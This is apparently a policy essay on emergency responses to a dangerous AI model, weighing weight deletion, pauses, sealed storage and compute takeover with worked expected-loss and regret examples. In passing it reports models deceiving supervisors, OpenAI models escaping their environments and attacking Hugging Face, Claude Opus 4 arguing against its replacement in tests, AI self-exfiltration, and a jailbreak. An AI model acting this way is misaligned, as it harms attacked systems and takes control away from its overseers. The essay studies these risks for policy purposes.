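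A single training run is still expensive. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts data from the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026. The most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. The record has therefore about doubled each year, slightly slower than the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found in an earlier study. If costs double each year, retraining a two-year-old model costs about a quarter as much as training a new one, and better methods reduce the cost further.

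The delay from retraining a deleted model may matter more than the money. Epoch AI projects that training runs for the most advanced models will last about nine months by around 2027, though possibly as early as 2025 or as late as 2029. After retraining, developers must also repeat the safety tests, because the old results apply only to the deleted model. A company with a lead of a few months could lose all of it.

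These estimates assume that the developer still has everything it needs to retrain the model. If a regulator also orders it to delete the training data, it has to find other data first. If a government has taken over its data centres, it has nowhere to train. Deletion followed by a takeover of the data centres is therefore much harder to reverse than deletion alone.

A developer can shorten the delay by keeping an early checkpoint, perhaps one from before reinforcement learning made the model good at attacking computer networks. But anyone who steals that checkpoint gets the same head start.

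### What retraining does not bring back

Retraining a deleted model with the same data and code will rarely produce the same weights. Training starts from random numbers and uses the data in a random order. Engineers can record and repeat both, but thousands of chips may add up numbers in a different order the second time. This changes the rounding, and the tiny differences grow over a long run. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from its own attempts, so one different attempt early on can change what it learns later. The replacement will probably do about as well on most tests, but it may not have the same faults as the original.

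Deleting a model's weights makes its faults harder to investigate. Suppose a model deceived the people supervising it. The logs record what it did, but investigators also want to know whether it would have done the same if it had been sure nobody was watching. To find out, they have to test the model in new situations or examine its internal workings, and both require the weights. Without them, investigators can retrain the model, but if the new one behaves honestly, they can't tell whether the engineers removed the cause or whether the fault arose by chance and may come back. If the new model also deceives them, the data or the method is probably to blame, but they have rebuilt a dangerous model.

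Investigators may not know at first what to look for. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI did not disclose until days later that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). A developer that deleted its experimental models after every test might have only logs left by the time such news arrived.

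The company may also want to delete the weights to keep its victims from using them to prove negligence. Outside investigators should therefore examine a model before its owner destroys it, unless the danger is too urgent to allow this.

### Copies that survive

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Developers keep backups in several places, and a machine that is offline during the deletion may still hold a copy. Cloud companies may hold more copies to run the model for customers. The developer can ask them to delete these but has to trust their answer, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

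A partner can keep copies of data for years. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the dating site OkCupid gave the photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in 2014 without the users' knowledge. Clarifai certified only in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, after the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had reached a settlement with OkCupid.

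Rivals can also reproduce part of a model without its weights by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If Anthropic deleted Claude's weights, MiniMax's models would keep whatever they had learned from it.

If criminals have already stolen a model, deleting the original can help them. They can still use their copy, so the danger to everyone else is no smaller, but the owner permanently loses the model and defenders can no longer study it. An owner who suspects a theft should therefore keep a secure copy.

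### A promise to keep the weights, and an objection

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model that it releases or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists, to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors" (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). Some users prefer an older model to its successor, and researchers can still learn from old models by comparing them with new ones. Keeping the weights might also improve safety, because a model may be less likely to misbehave to avoid replacement if replacement does not mean destruction. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and it sometimes misbehaved when the test left it no acceptable way to prevent this.

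Anthropic's fourth reason, which it calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. If so, a similar replacement would not make up for the loss, and deletion would be more like the extinction of Sunstein's tigers than the loss of a factory. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* calls the promise a good precedent but expresses doubt that it does much for the models directly. Stored weights are inactive, so a model presumably benefits only if somebody runs it again.

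Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights costs it little, because storing a model is much cheaper than keeping it available to customers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that the promise went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) describes the first full retirement under the new policy, which took place in January 2026 and included an interview with the model.

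In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom accepts that old models are useful for research and that some caution about their welfare is reasonable. But he thinks a company should never have built a model that it has to placate, and he sees a serious danger in Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights. Developers often discover new abilities in a model months after releasing it, and one of these could be skill at designing biological weapons. An outsider might then steal the weights, or an AI might copy itself out of the company. Haggstrom argues that Anthropic should break its promise if the danger is severe enough, and that it should not have made the promise if such a case is plausible.

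The objection is a good one, because a promise never to delete weights also gives up an option. Anthropic could keep the benefits by adding an exception for severe danger. The present wording covers only models that the company has released or used heavily, so Anthropic is already free to delete an experimental model that fails its first safety tests.

### Theft and publication

Once thieves have the weights, the owner cannot regain sole control of them. Keeping a dangerous model can therefore be the irreversible step, as letting sewage into the lake was. Some developers deliberately give up control by publishing their weights. Publication is the surest way to preserve a model, and it lets outside researchers study the model without the developer's permission, but the developer can never withdraw it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*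 (2026) points to the risks of losing that control.

Publishing a dangerous model is harder to undo than deleting it. A developer can recover most of a deleted model's abilities by paying for another training run, but can't pay everyone who downloaded a published model to erase it.

Neither storing the weights privately nor deleting them is the more flexible choice in Graham-Tomasi's sense. An owner who stores them can still publish or delete them later, but can no longer keep them out of criminal hands once they are stolen. Deleting the weights before a theft prevents this. The choice therefore depends on how secure the storage is.

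### Sealed storage

The most secure form of storage keeps one encrypted copy on drives that never connect to a network, and divides the key among several people or institutions. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key in 1979. To let any two of five holders recover it, an engineer treats the key as a number and draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at that height. Each holder receives one point on the line. Two points determine the line and so reveal the key, while a single point is consistent with every possible key. If the engineer uses a parabola instead, it takes three points. (Real systems do the same with a finite set of whole numbers.)

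The owner has to choose how many shares are needed to decrypt the file. Suppose there are five holders. Over the whole storage period, thieves have a 10 percent chance of obtaining any given share, and each holder has a 10 percent chance of losing theirs. These events are independent, and the thieves already have the encrypted file.

| Shares needed | Chance that thieves can open the file | Chance that the holders cannot open it |
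|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

With three shares, both failures are unlikely. The real risks are higher if one event can affect several holders at once. A government could force all the holders in its territory to hand over their shares, and a flaw in shared software could expose every share. The owner can reduce these risks by choosing holders in different countries who use different systems.

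Sealed storage also makes later deletion more reliable. If three of the five holders destroy their shares, nobody can open the encrypted file or any stolen copy of it, so the holders don't need to track down the copies. Any copy of the weights made before the engineers encrypted them would still be usable.

The greatest remaining risk arises when researchers decrypt the weights to run the model, because it can then act or leak like any other. Using an isolated computer reduces this risk, but OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the environments that were supposed to contain them. Researchers can also limit the risk by decrypting the weights only for planned experiments.

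A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping a dangerous model in an isolated facility for a limited time, so that safety researchers could study it, and then deleting it permanently. A deadline makes sense because the value of the evidence falls as researchers finish their work, while the risk of theft continues. The model would be deleted on schedule unless its holders agreed to extend the deadline. Immediate deletion is better if nobody can secure the weights quickly enough, or if the possible harm is so great that even a small chance of theft outweighs what researchers could learn.

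### Deletion as a legal remedy

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models mainly because of how the companies obtained their data. The FTC first did so in 2019, in the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data from Facebook users (Mintz, 2024). The order covered any algorithm derived even partly from that data.

The next case concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition, kept photos after promising to delete them and used millions of facial images from users' photos to develop its own technology. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the models as well as the photos, and Mintz reports that it had 90 days to do so. Each violation of a final order could bring a penalty of up to $43,280, which would be small for a leading AI developer today.

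In 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. WW had to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from the data. It is unclear whether any such algorithms existed. The government had not alleged that WW trained algorithms on the data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

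In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) objects that orders to delete a model can be grossly disproportionate. A company might have to destroy a valuable model because a tiny part of its training data was unlawful, even if that part contributed nothing to the model's value or to any harm. He wants courts to consider how blameworthy the company was, who would suffer from the deletion and whether a milder remedy would work.

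Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, adds that deleting a model can hurt companies that did nothing wrong, because many products may depend on it. Deletion can also be hard to enforce. In its settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition, the FTC told Rite Aid to instruct other companies that had received its images to delete them and any models derived from them. Those companies were not parties to the settlement, so it was unclear what would happen if they refused.

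The FTC may be losing interest in the remedy. Law360 reports that the agency's 2026 settlement with the dating site in the Clarifai case did not require anyone to delete data.

These orders are a poor guide to an AI emergency because the FTC uses them to deprive a company of what it gained by breaking the law. They achieve this even if the company later trains an equally capable model on lawful data. In an emergency, that second model could be as dangerous as the first.

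### What happened after safety incidents

No developer appears to have deleted an advanced model because of a safety incident in 2025 or 2026. Governments and companies restricted access instead. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models, which drew wide criticism, according to Digital Journal's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026). The government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards (Masnick, *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic shut off access but did not have to destroy anything, so the government could make the models available again by lifting the controls.

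In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. A company that withholds a model can still study, repair or delete it later. Meanwhile, the public's safety depends on how well the company guards the weights and controls its own use of the model.

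## How do the three measures rank in a crisis?

Pausing ranks first if an inquiry will soon show whether the model is dangerous and the pause prevents most of the harm in the meantime. Deletion ranks first if the model is probably dangerous, and taking over compute ranks first only in special cases. The ranking depends on the probabilities and the size of each loss, so this section works through one example with invented figures.

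### The example

A government suspects that a company's new model is dangerous. The probability that it is dangerous is *p*, and the government will learn the truth from an inquiry in a month. If the company carries on and the model is dangerous, it does 100 units of harm before the inquiry ends. If the model is safe, carrying on does no harm.

The government could instead order a pause, delete the model or take over the company's compute. Each measure causes some loss even if the model is safe, and none prevents all the harm if the model is dangerous. After a pause or a takeover, the government lets a safe model resume and deletes a dangerous one, at a further loss of 30. A takeover also carries a probability *q* that officials never return control, which would be a loss of 60.

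| Measure | Cost in any case | Harm if dangerous | Later deletion if dangerous | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 | None | 100*p* |
| Pause | 3 | 20 | 30 | 3 + 50*p* |
| Delete | 30 | 5 | None | 30 + 5*p* |
| Take over compute | 8 + 60*q* | 10 | 30 | 8 + 60*q* + 40*p* |

Pausing is better than continuing when 3 + 50*p* is less than 100*p*, which is true when *p* is above 0.06. It is better than deleting when 3 + 50*p* is less than 30 + 5*p*, which is true when *p* is below 0.6. The next table gives the expected losses when *q* is 0.2.

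| Chance that the model is dangerous | Continue | Pause | Delete | Take over compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 4 | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 8 | 30.5 | 24 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 31.5 | 32 |
| 60% | 60 | 33 | 33 | 44 |
| 80% | 80 | 43 | 34 | 52 |

At 30 percent, the order from best to worst is pause, continue, delete, take over. The takeover comes last even though its residual harm is half that of the pause, because the risk of never getting control back adds 12 to its expected loss.

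A smaller risk that officials keep control would not improve the takeover's ranking much. Compared with a pause, the takeover prevents a further 10 of harm if the model is dangerous, but it costs 5 + 60*q* more whether or not the model is dangerous. So it is better than a pause only if *p* is above 0.5 + 6*q*. It is better than deletion only if *p* is below (22 − 60*q*)/35. Both conditions can hold only if *q* is below 1/60, or about 1.7 percent. Even if officials were certain to return control, the takeover would rank first only when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.63.

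### What the inquiry is worth

Now suppose that the inquiry will find nothing, so the government has to decide after the pause without new information. With *p* at 0.3, the pause still causes a loss of 3 and leaves an expected residual harm of 6. Letting the model resume then adds an expected loss of 30, and deleting it adds a loss of 30. Either way, pausing has a total expected loss of 39, which is worse than continuing (30) or deleting at once (31.5).

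The quasi-option value of the pause is therefore 39 − 18 = 21. A takeover gains the same 21 from the news, so the prospect of learning is no reason to prefer one to the other. The OECD chapter on quasi-option value instead compares waiting with the best immediate choice, which gives 30 − 18 = 12. A government should pay up to 12 for the inquiry if it has not yet chosen a measure, and up to 21 if it has already ordered a pause.

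In this example, news is worth the most, 21, when *p* is 0.3, because the government would otherwise be indifferent between resuming and deleting. It is worth 7 if *p* is 0.1 and 12 if *p* is 0.6.

If the inquiry succeeds only with probability λ, the pause has an expected loss of 39 − 21λ. This is less than 30 if λ is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. If the government is sure to learn nothing during the pause, then pausing is not the best choice for any value of *p* in this example. It could still make sense if people used the month to build defences, which the example leaves out.

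### When a pause does not contain the harm

Halting training does not stop a model that is already running, so the residual harm could be much more than 20. With *p* at 0.3, the pause ranks first until its residual harm reaches 60.

If the residual harm is 80, pausing has an expected loss of 3 + 110*p*, which is higher than the expected loss of 100*p* from continuing at every *p*. Deletion is better than pausing once *p* is above about 0.26, but it is better than continuing only once *p* is above about 0.32. With *p* at 0.3, the best choice is therefore to continue. A government that compared only pausing and deletion would delete the model too soon.

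A takeover does best when the harm comes from somewhere the other measures can't reach. Suppose thieves are running a copy of the model in a data centre that the government could control. Pausing the company's training or deleting the company's own copy would then leave a residual harm of 80, while a takeover would still leave 10. With *q* at 0.2, the takeover ranks first whenever *p* is above one third. With *p* at 0.5, it would rank first even if the chance of never getting control back were as high as 36 percent.

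### When nobody knows the probability

The calculations so far require a value for *p*, and in a crisis experts may disagree about it completely. When people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, economists call the situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives catastrophic harm from AI as a possible example. He asks on what basis anyone could put the chance of horrific harm within 50 years at 10 percent rather than 60.

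A rough range is often enough to make a decision. Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis, which means finding the value at which the decision would change and asking whether the true value could lie beyond it. Pausing ranks first for any *p* between 0.06 and 0.6, as long as *q* is above 1.7 percent. An expert who puts the danger at 10 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent can therefore agree to pause.

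The government can also rule out some choices without estimating *p*. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, call an action dominated if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. With *q* at 0.2, a takeover loses 20 if the model is safe and 60 if it is dangerous. A pause loses 3 if the model is safe and 53 if it is dangerous, so it dominates the takeover. The pause dominates whenever *q* is above about 8 percent.

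Another suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, a principle Sunstein calls essentially arbitrary. The result depends on how the possibilities are listed. If they are "safe" and "dangerous", *p* is 0.5 and the government should pause. If they are "safe", "dangerous because it can hack" and "dangerous because it can help build biological weapons", *p* is two thirds and the government should delete the model, though nobody has learned anything new.

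Two other rules use no probabilities for *p*. The statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. In 1951 Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book, suggested using regret instead. An action's regret is its loss minus the loss from the action that would have been best in the same circumstances. Under Savage's rule, the government chooses the action whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

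The table applies both rules with *q* at 0.2, counting the risk of a permanent takeover at its average cost of 12.

| Measure | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 0 | 65 |
| Pause | 3 | 53 | 3 | 18 |
| Delete | 30 | 35 | 30 | 0 |
| Take over compute | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25 |

Deletion has the smallest worst-case loss, 35, while pausing has the smallest maximum regret, 18. (The expected loss from pausing at *p* = 0.3 is also 18, by coincidence.) If *q* is unknown too, the worst-case loss from a takeover rises to 108, which is more than the worst-case loss from continuing.

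Dominitz and Manski explain that once a planner has discarded the dominated actions, no single rule is right for choosing among the rest. Theorists have compared the rules by the principles of consistent choice each satisfies, an approach that goes back to Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951). The practical objections to both rules are easier to see in the example.

### Objections to minimizing the worst loss

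A government that follows Wald's rule deletes the model whether the probability of danger is 90 percent or one in a million, as long as it can't rule the danger out. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it can make evidence useless.

Suppose the choice is only between continuing and deleting, and a quick test gives the right answer 95 percent of the time. If the government follows the test and the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 0.95 × 35 + 0.05 × 100 = 38.25. Deleting without a test never loses more than 35, so under Wald's rule the government ignores the test, as it would any test that could miss a danger, however rarely. Under Savage's rule it follows the test, because the greatest expected regret is only 3.25, compared with 30 for deleting regardless. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, notes that the same thing happens when doctors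 use trial data to choose a treatment, and gives this as a practical reason to prefer regret.

Another weakness is that one terrible possibility can determine the choice, even if the choice hardly affects the resulting loss. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes this problem for energy planners. Suppose the example also includes the possibility that thieves have already copied the model and will do harm of 500 whatever the government does. In that case, continuing loses 500, pausing 503, a takeover 520 and deletion 530. Continuing now has the smallest worst loss, though only by 3, so the government does nothing. The greatest regret from pausing is still 18, and Savage's rule still leads to a pause.

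Sunstein's main objection to the rule is that avoiding the worst case can require too great a sacrifice. When safety requires almost no sacrifice, the rule is obviously right and hardly needs a defence. He builds on three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made sense when people can't estimate probabilities, care little about what they might gain beyond the safe outcome, and could hardly accept the worst outcome. Deletion doesn't meet the second condition here, because it loses 27 more than a pause if the model is safe and 18 less if the model is dangerous.

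A cautious measure can have its own worst case. If deleting a safe model loses 60 instead of 30 because the model would have produced a valuable medicine, Wald's rule favours a pause. The rule therefore favours drastic action only if the government ignores what that action might destroy.

The government may also face many suspect models at once. Sunstein warns that a society could use up its resources on a few uncertain catastrophes and have none left for more likely harms. Suppose there are ten models like the one in the example, and at most one is dangerous. Deleting all ten could lose 305, while pausing all ten could lose at most 80. Wald's rule leads to deletion if the government considers each model separately, but to pausing if it considers them together. Anderson and Zachary found the same inconsistency between judging projects separately and jointly, and it affects Savage's rule as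 well.

Sunstein rejects the common objection that the rule makes sense only for someone with an infinite dislike of risk. The objection depends on comparing a tiny chance of disaster with a large chance of gain, but here nobody knows the chances. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn would be imprudent. But he notes that some earlier writers applied such reasoning to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that now look badly out of date.

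### Objections to minimizing regret

Regret depends on what else the government could have done, so adding an option it rejects can still change which of the others it chooses. Suppose an official proposes switching off every data centre in the country, which would lose 50 if the model is safe and 10 if it is dangerous. The greatest regret from this proposal is 50, so the government rejects it. But the smallest possible loss if the model is dangerous is now 10 instead of 35, so the greatest regret from pausing rises from 18 to 43. The government now chooses deletion, which has a greatest regret of 30.

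Someone who wants the company to continue can use the same trick by proposing to release the model to everyone at once, which would gain 80 if the model is safe and lose 200 if it is dangerous. The government would reject this proposal too, but adding it would give continuing the smallest maximum regret, 80, compared with 83 for pausing.

Anderson and Zachary prove that such a manipulation is always possible for any choice that is best in some circumstances. They also prove that, with three or more choices, the only regret-based rules immune to it amount to minimizing expected loss with some set of probabilities. A better formula for combining regrets therefore won't let a planner avoid both probabilities and this kind of manipulation.

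Manski replies that consistency of this kind has no value in itself, and that a rule should be judged by how well the chosen action turns out. When Savage's rule picks a single action, no other action dominates it. This is a fair defence when the list of choices is fixed, but in a crisis, companies and officials help write the list and may shape it to get the result they want. The government could reduce this risk by agreeing on the list before anyone calculates the regrets.

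Savage's rule can also select a measure that no probability would justify. If a pause leaves a residual harm of 80, as in the earlier case, the greatest regret is 78 for pausing, 65 for continuing, 30 for deleting and 25 for a takeover. The rule therefore selects the takeover. But when *q* is 0.2, at least one of continuing and deleting has a lower expected loss than the takeover at every possible *p*. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example with three scenarios.

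Neither rule is safe to follow mechanically. In the original example, the main reason to pause is that pausing ranks first over a wide range of probabilities. Savage's rule provides a second reason, which is that a government that pauses will never be far from the best choice. Someone would prefer deletion only if they thought danger was more likely than not, or cared much more about losses above 35 than the figures reflect.

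### Acting in sequence

A pause followed by deletion puts the irreversible step last. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, propose treating AI regulation in general as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. This requires regulators to monitor results and reopen their decisions when evidence arrives.

Some of that evidence concerns how well the measure itself works. Suppose *p* is 0.4 and nobody knows how well a pause will contain the harm. The residual harm is equally likely to be 20 or 80, and the first three days will show which. If the government had to choose one measure for the whole month, deletion would be best, with an expected loss of 32 compared with 35 for the pause.

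The government can do better by starting with a pause. If the pause works, the expected loss is 23. If it doesn't, the government deletes the model after three days, having suffered a tenth of the month's costs and residual harm, and the expected loss is 35.5. The average is 29.25. The few days of extra danger are worth accepting because they may save the government from deleting a safe model, but they wouldn't be if all the harm could come on the first day.

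A pause can also go on too long. If *p* is again 0.3 and each month of inquiry has an even chance of finding the answer, a single month's pause has an expected loss of 28.5. If the government can extend the pause as often as it likes, the expected loss falls only to 27, because each further month brings the same costs and residual harm.

An inquiry that has failed for several months may also be unlikely to succeed in the next month. Once the chance of an answer in the coming month falls below 3/7, the government should stop extending the pause and choose between resuming and deleting. It should set that condition at the beginning.

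The government can try a pause first and hold a takeover in reserve. If the company refuses to stop, or the model turns up on someone else's chips, the government can then take control. This way, it risks a permanent takeover only if the pause has failed.

### Sealing the weights

Instead of deleting a suspect model, the government could order the company to stop running it and lock the weights in sealed storage until the inquiry ends. Suppose this costs 6, which is more than a pause costs because customers lose access to the model. If the model is dangerous, there is still harm of 5, as with deletion, plus a 2 percent chance of a theft that does harm of 100. Including the cost of later deleting a dangerous model, the expected loss is 6 + 37*p*.

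| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | Continue |
| 6% to 23% | Pause |
| 23% to 75% | Seal the weights |
| Above 75% | Delete |

Sealed storage replaces both pausing and deletion as the option with the lowest expected loss over part of the range. At 30 percent its expected loss is 17.1, slightly less than the 18 from a pause. Its greatest regret is only 8, so Savage's rule would strongly favour it. Wald's rule would still lead to deletion, because the worst loss from sealing the weights is 43.

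However, the advantage over pausing is fragile. It disappears at 30 percent if the chance of theft is above 5 percent. It also disappears if sealing the weights hinders study enough to lower the chance of an answer within the month below about 96 percent. Researchers therefore need a secure way to run the model for their tests.

The government can still choose sealed storage after the inquiry has found the model dangerous. Deletion loses 30, but part of that loss might be avoidable if researchers can later repair the model. If the chance of a repair is *r* and the chance of theft in the meantime is *t*, keeping the weights has an expected benefit of 30*r* and an expected loss of 100*t*. With a 40 percent chance of repair, the government should keep them if the chance of theft is below 12 percent. If a theft could do harm of 1,000 rather than 100, the limit falls to 1.2 percent. This supports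 Haggstrom's view that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model would be reckless. A commenter on Haggstrom's essay compared sealed weights to preserved smallpox samples, which scientists may still need to study.

The price of storage hardly matters. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it at about $10,000 for thirty years, well under 0.1 percent of the cost of training the model. The post also points out that a company could delete an old model without anyone finding out. A government that orders sealed storage would have to check both that the company has kept the weights and that it has no other copies.

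### When a pause is too easy to order

Because a pause does little harm and is easy to end, officials may order one on very weak evidence. In the example, pausing does more harm than good if *p* is below 0.06. Suppose AI companies report 50 alarms in a year, each with a 2 percent chance of being real. Each pause has an expected loss of 4, compared with 2 for continuing. If the government pauses after every alarm, the extra expected losses total 100 over the year, as much as the harm from one dangerous model that nobody stops.

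The people who order a pause may not bear these losses themselves. An official who would take the full blame for a disaster but bear only a tenth of the cost of a pause would prefer to pause whenever 0.3 + 50*p* is less than 100*p*, which is when the danger exceeds 0.6 percent. Frequent pauses could also reduce the warnings the government receives, since a company that expects a pause whenever it reports a fault has a reason to report fewer.

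States of emergency provide some evidence about how governments use temporary powers. In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that at least 137 countries had one between 1985 and 2014. They also found that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters when declaring one is easier, but that this makes no such difference for political turmoil. An AI incident could resemble either kind of emergency, so it is unclear how far the natural-disaster result applies.

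Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that emergencies do more harm to basic human rights where governments can declare them more easily. They think it plausible that governments use natural disasters as a pretext to gain power. A pause in training takes away far fewer rights than a state of emergency, but officials would be tempted to use it the same way if the law let them add other powers to it.

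Requiring someone else's approval is the obvious remedy, but governments don't always obey such rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because a stricter rule gives a government more to violate.

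A better approach may be to make the agency that orders a pause compensate the company from its own budget. The official in the example would then face the full cost of 3 and have a reason to pause only when the danger is above 6 percent. The compensation would also make companies less reluctant to report faults. It should cover the cost of the delay but not reward a company for building a dangerous model.

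Requiring officials to check the evidence first would prevent some needless pauses, but any pause would start later. If the chance of danger is 30 percent, the government has time for a short check, because pausing remains the best of the original choices until the residual harm has tripled from 20 to 60. If the model could do that much harm within hours, officials should order the pause first and have someone outside the agency review it within days.
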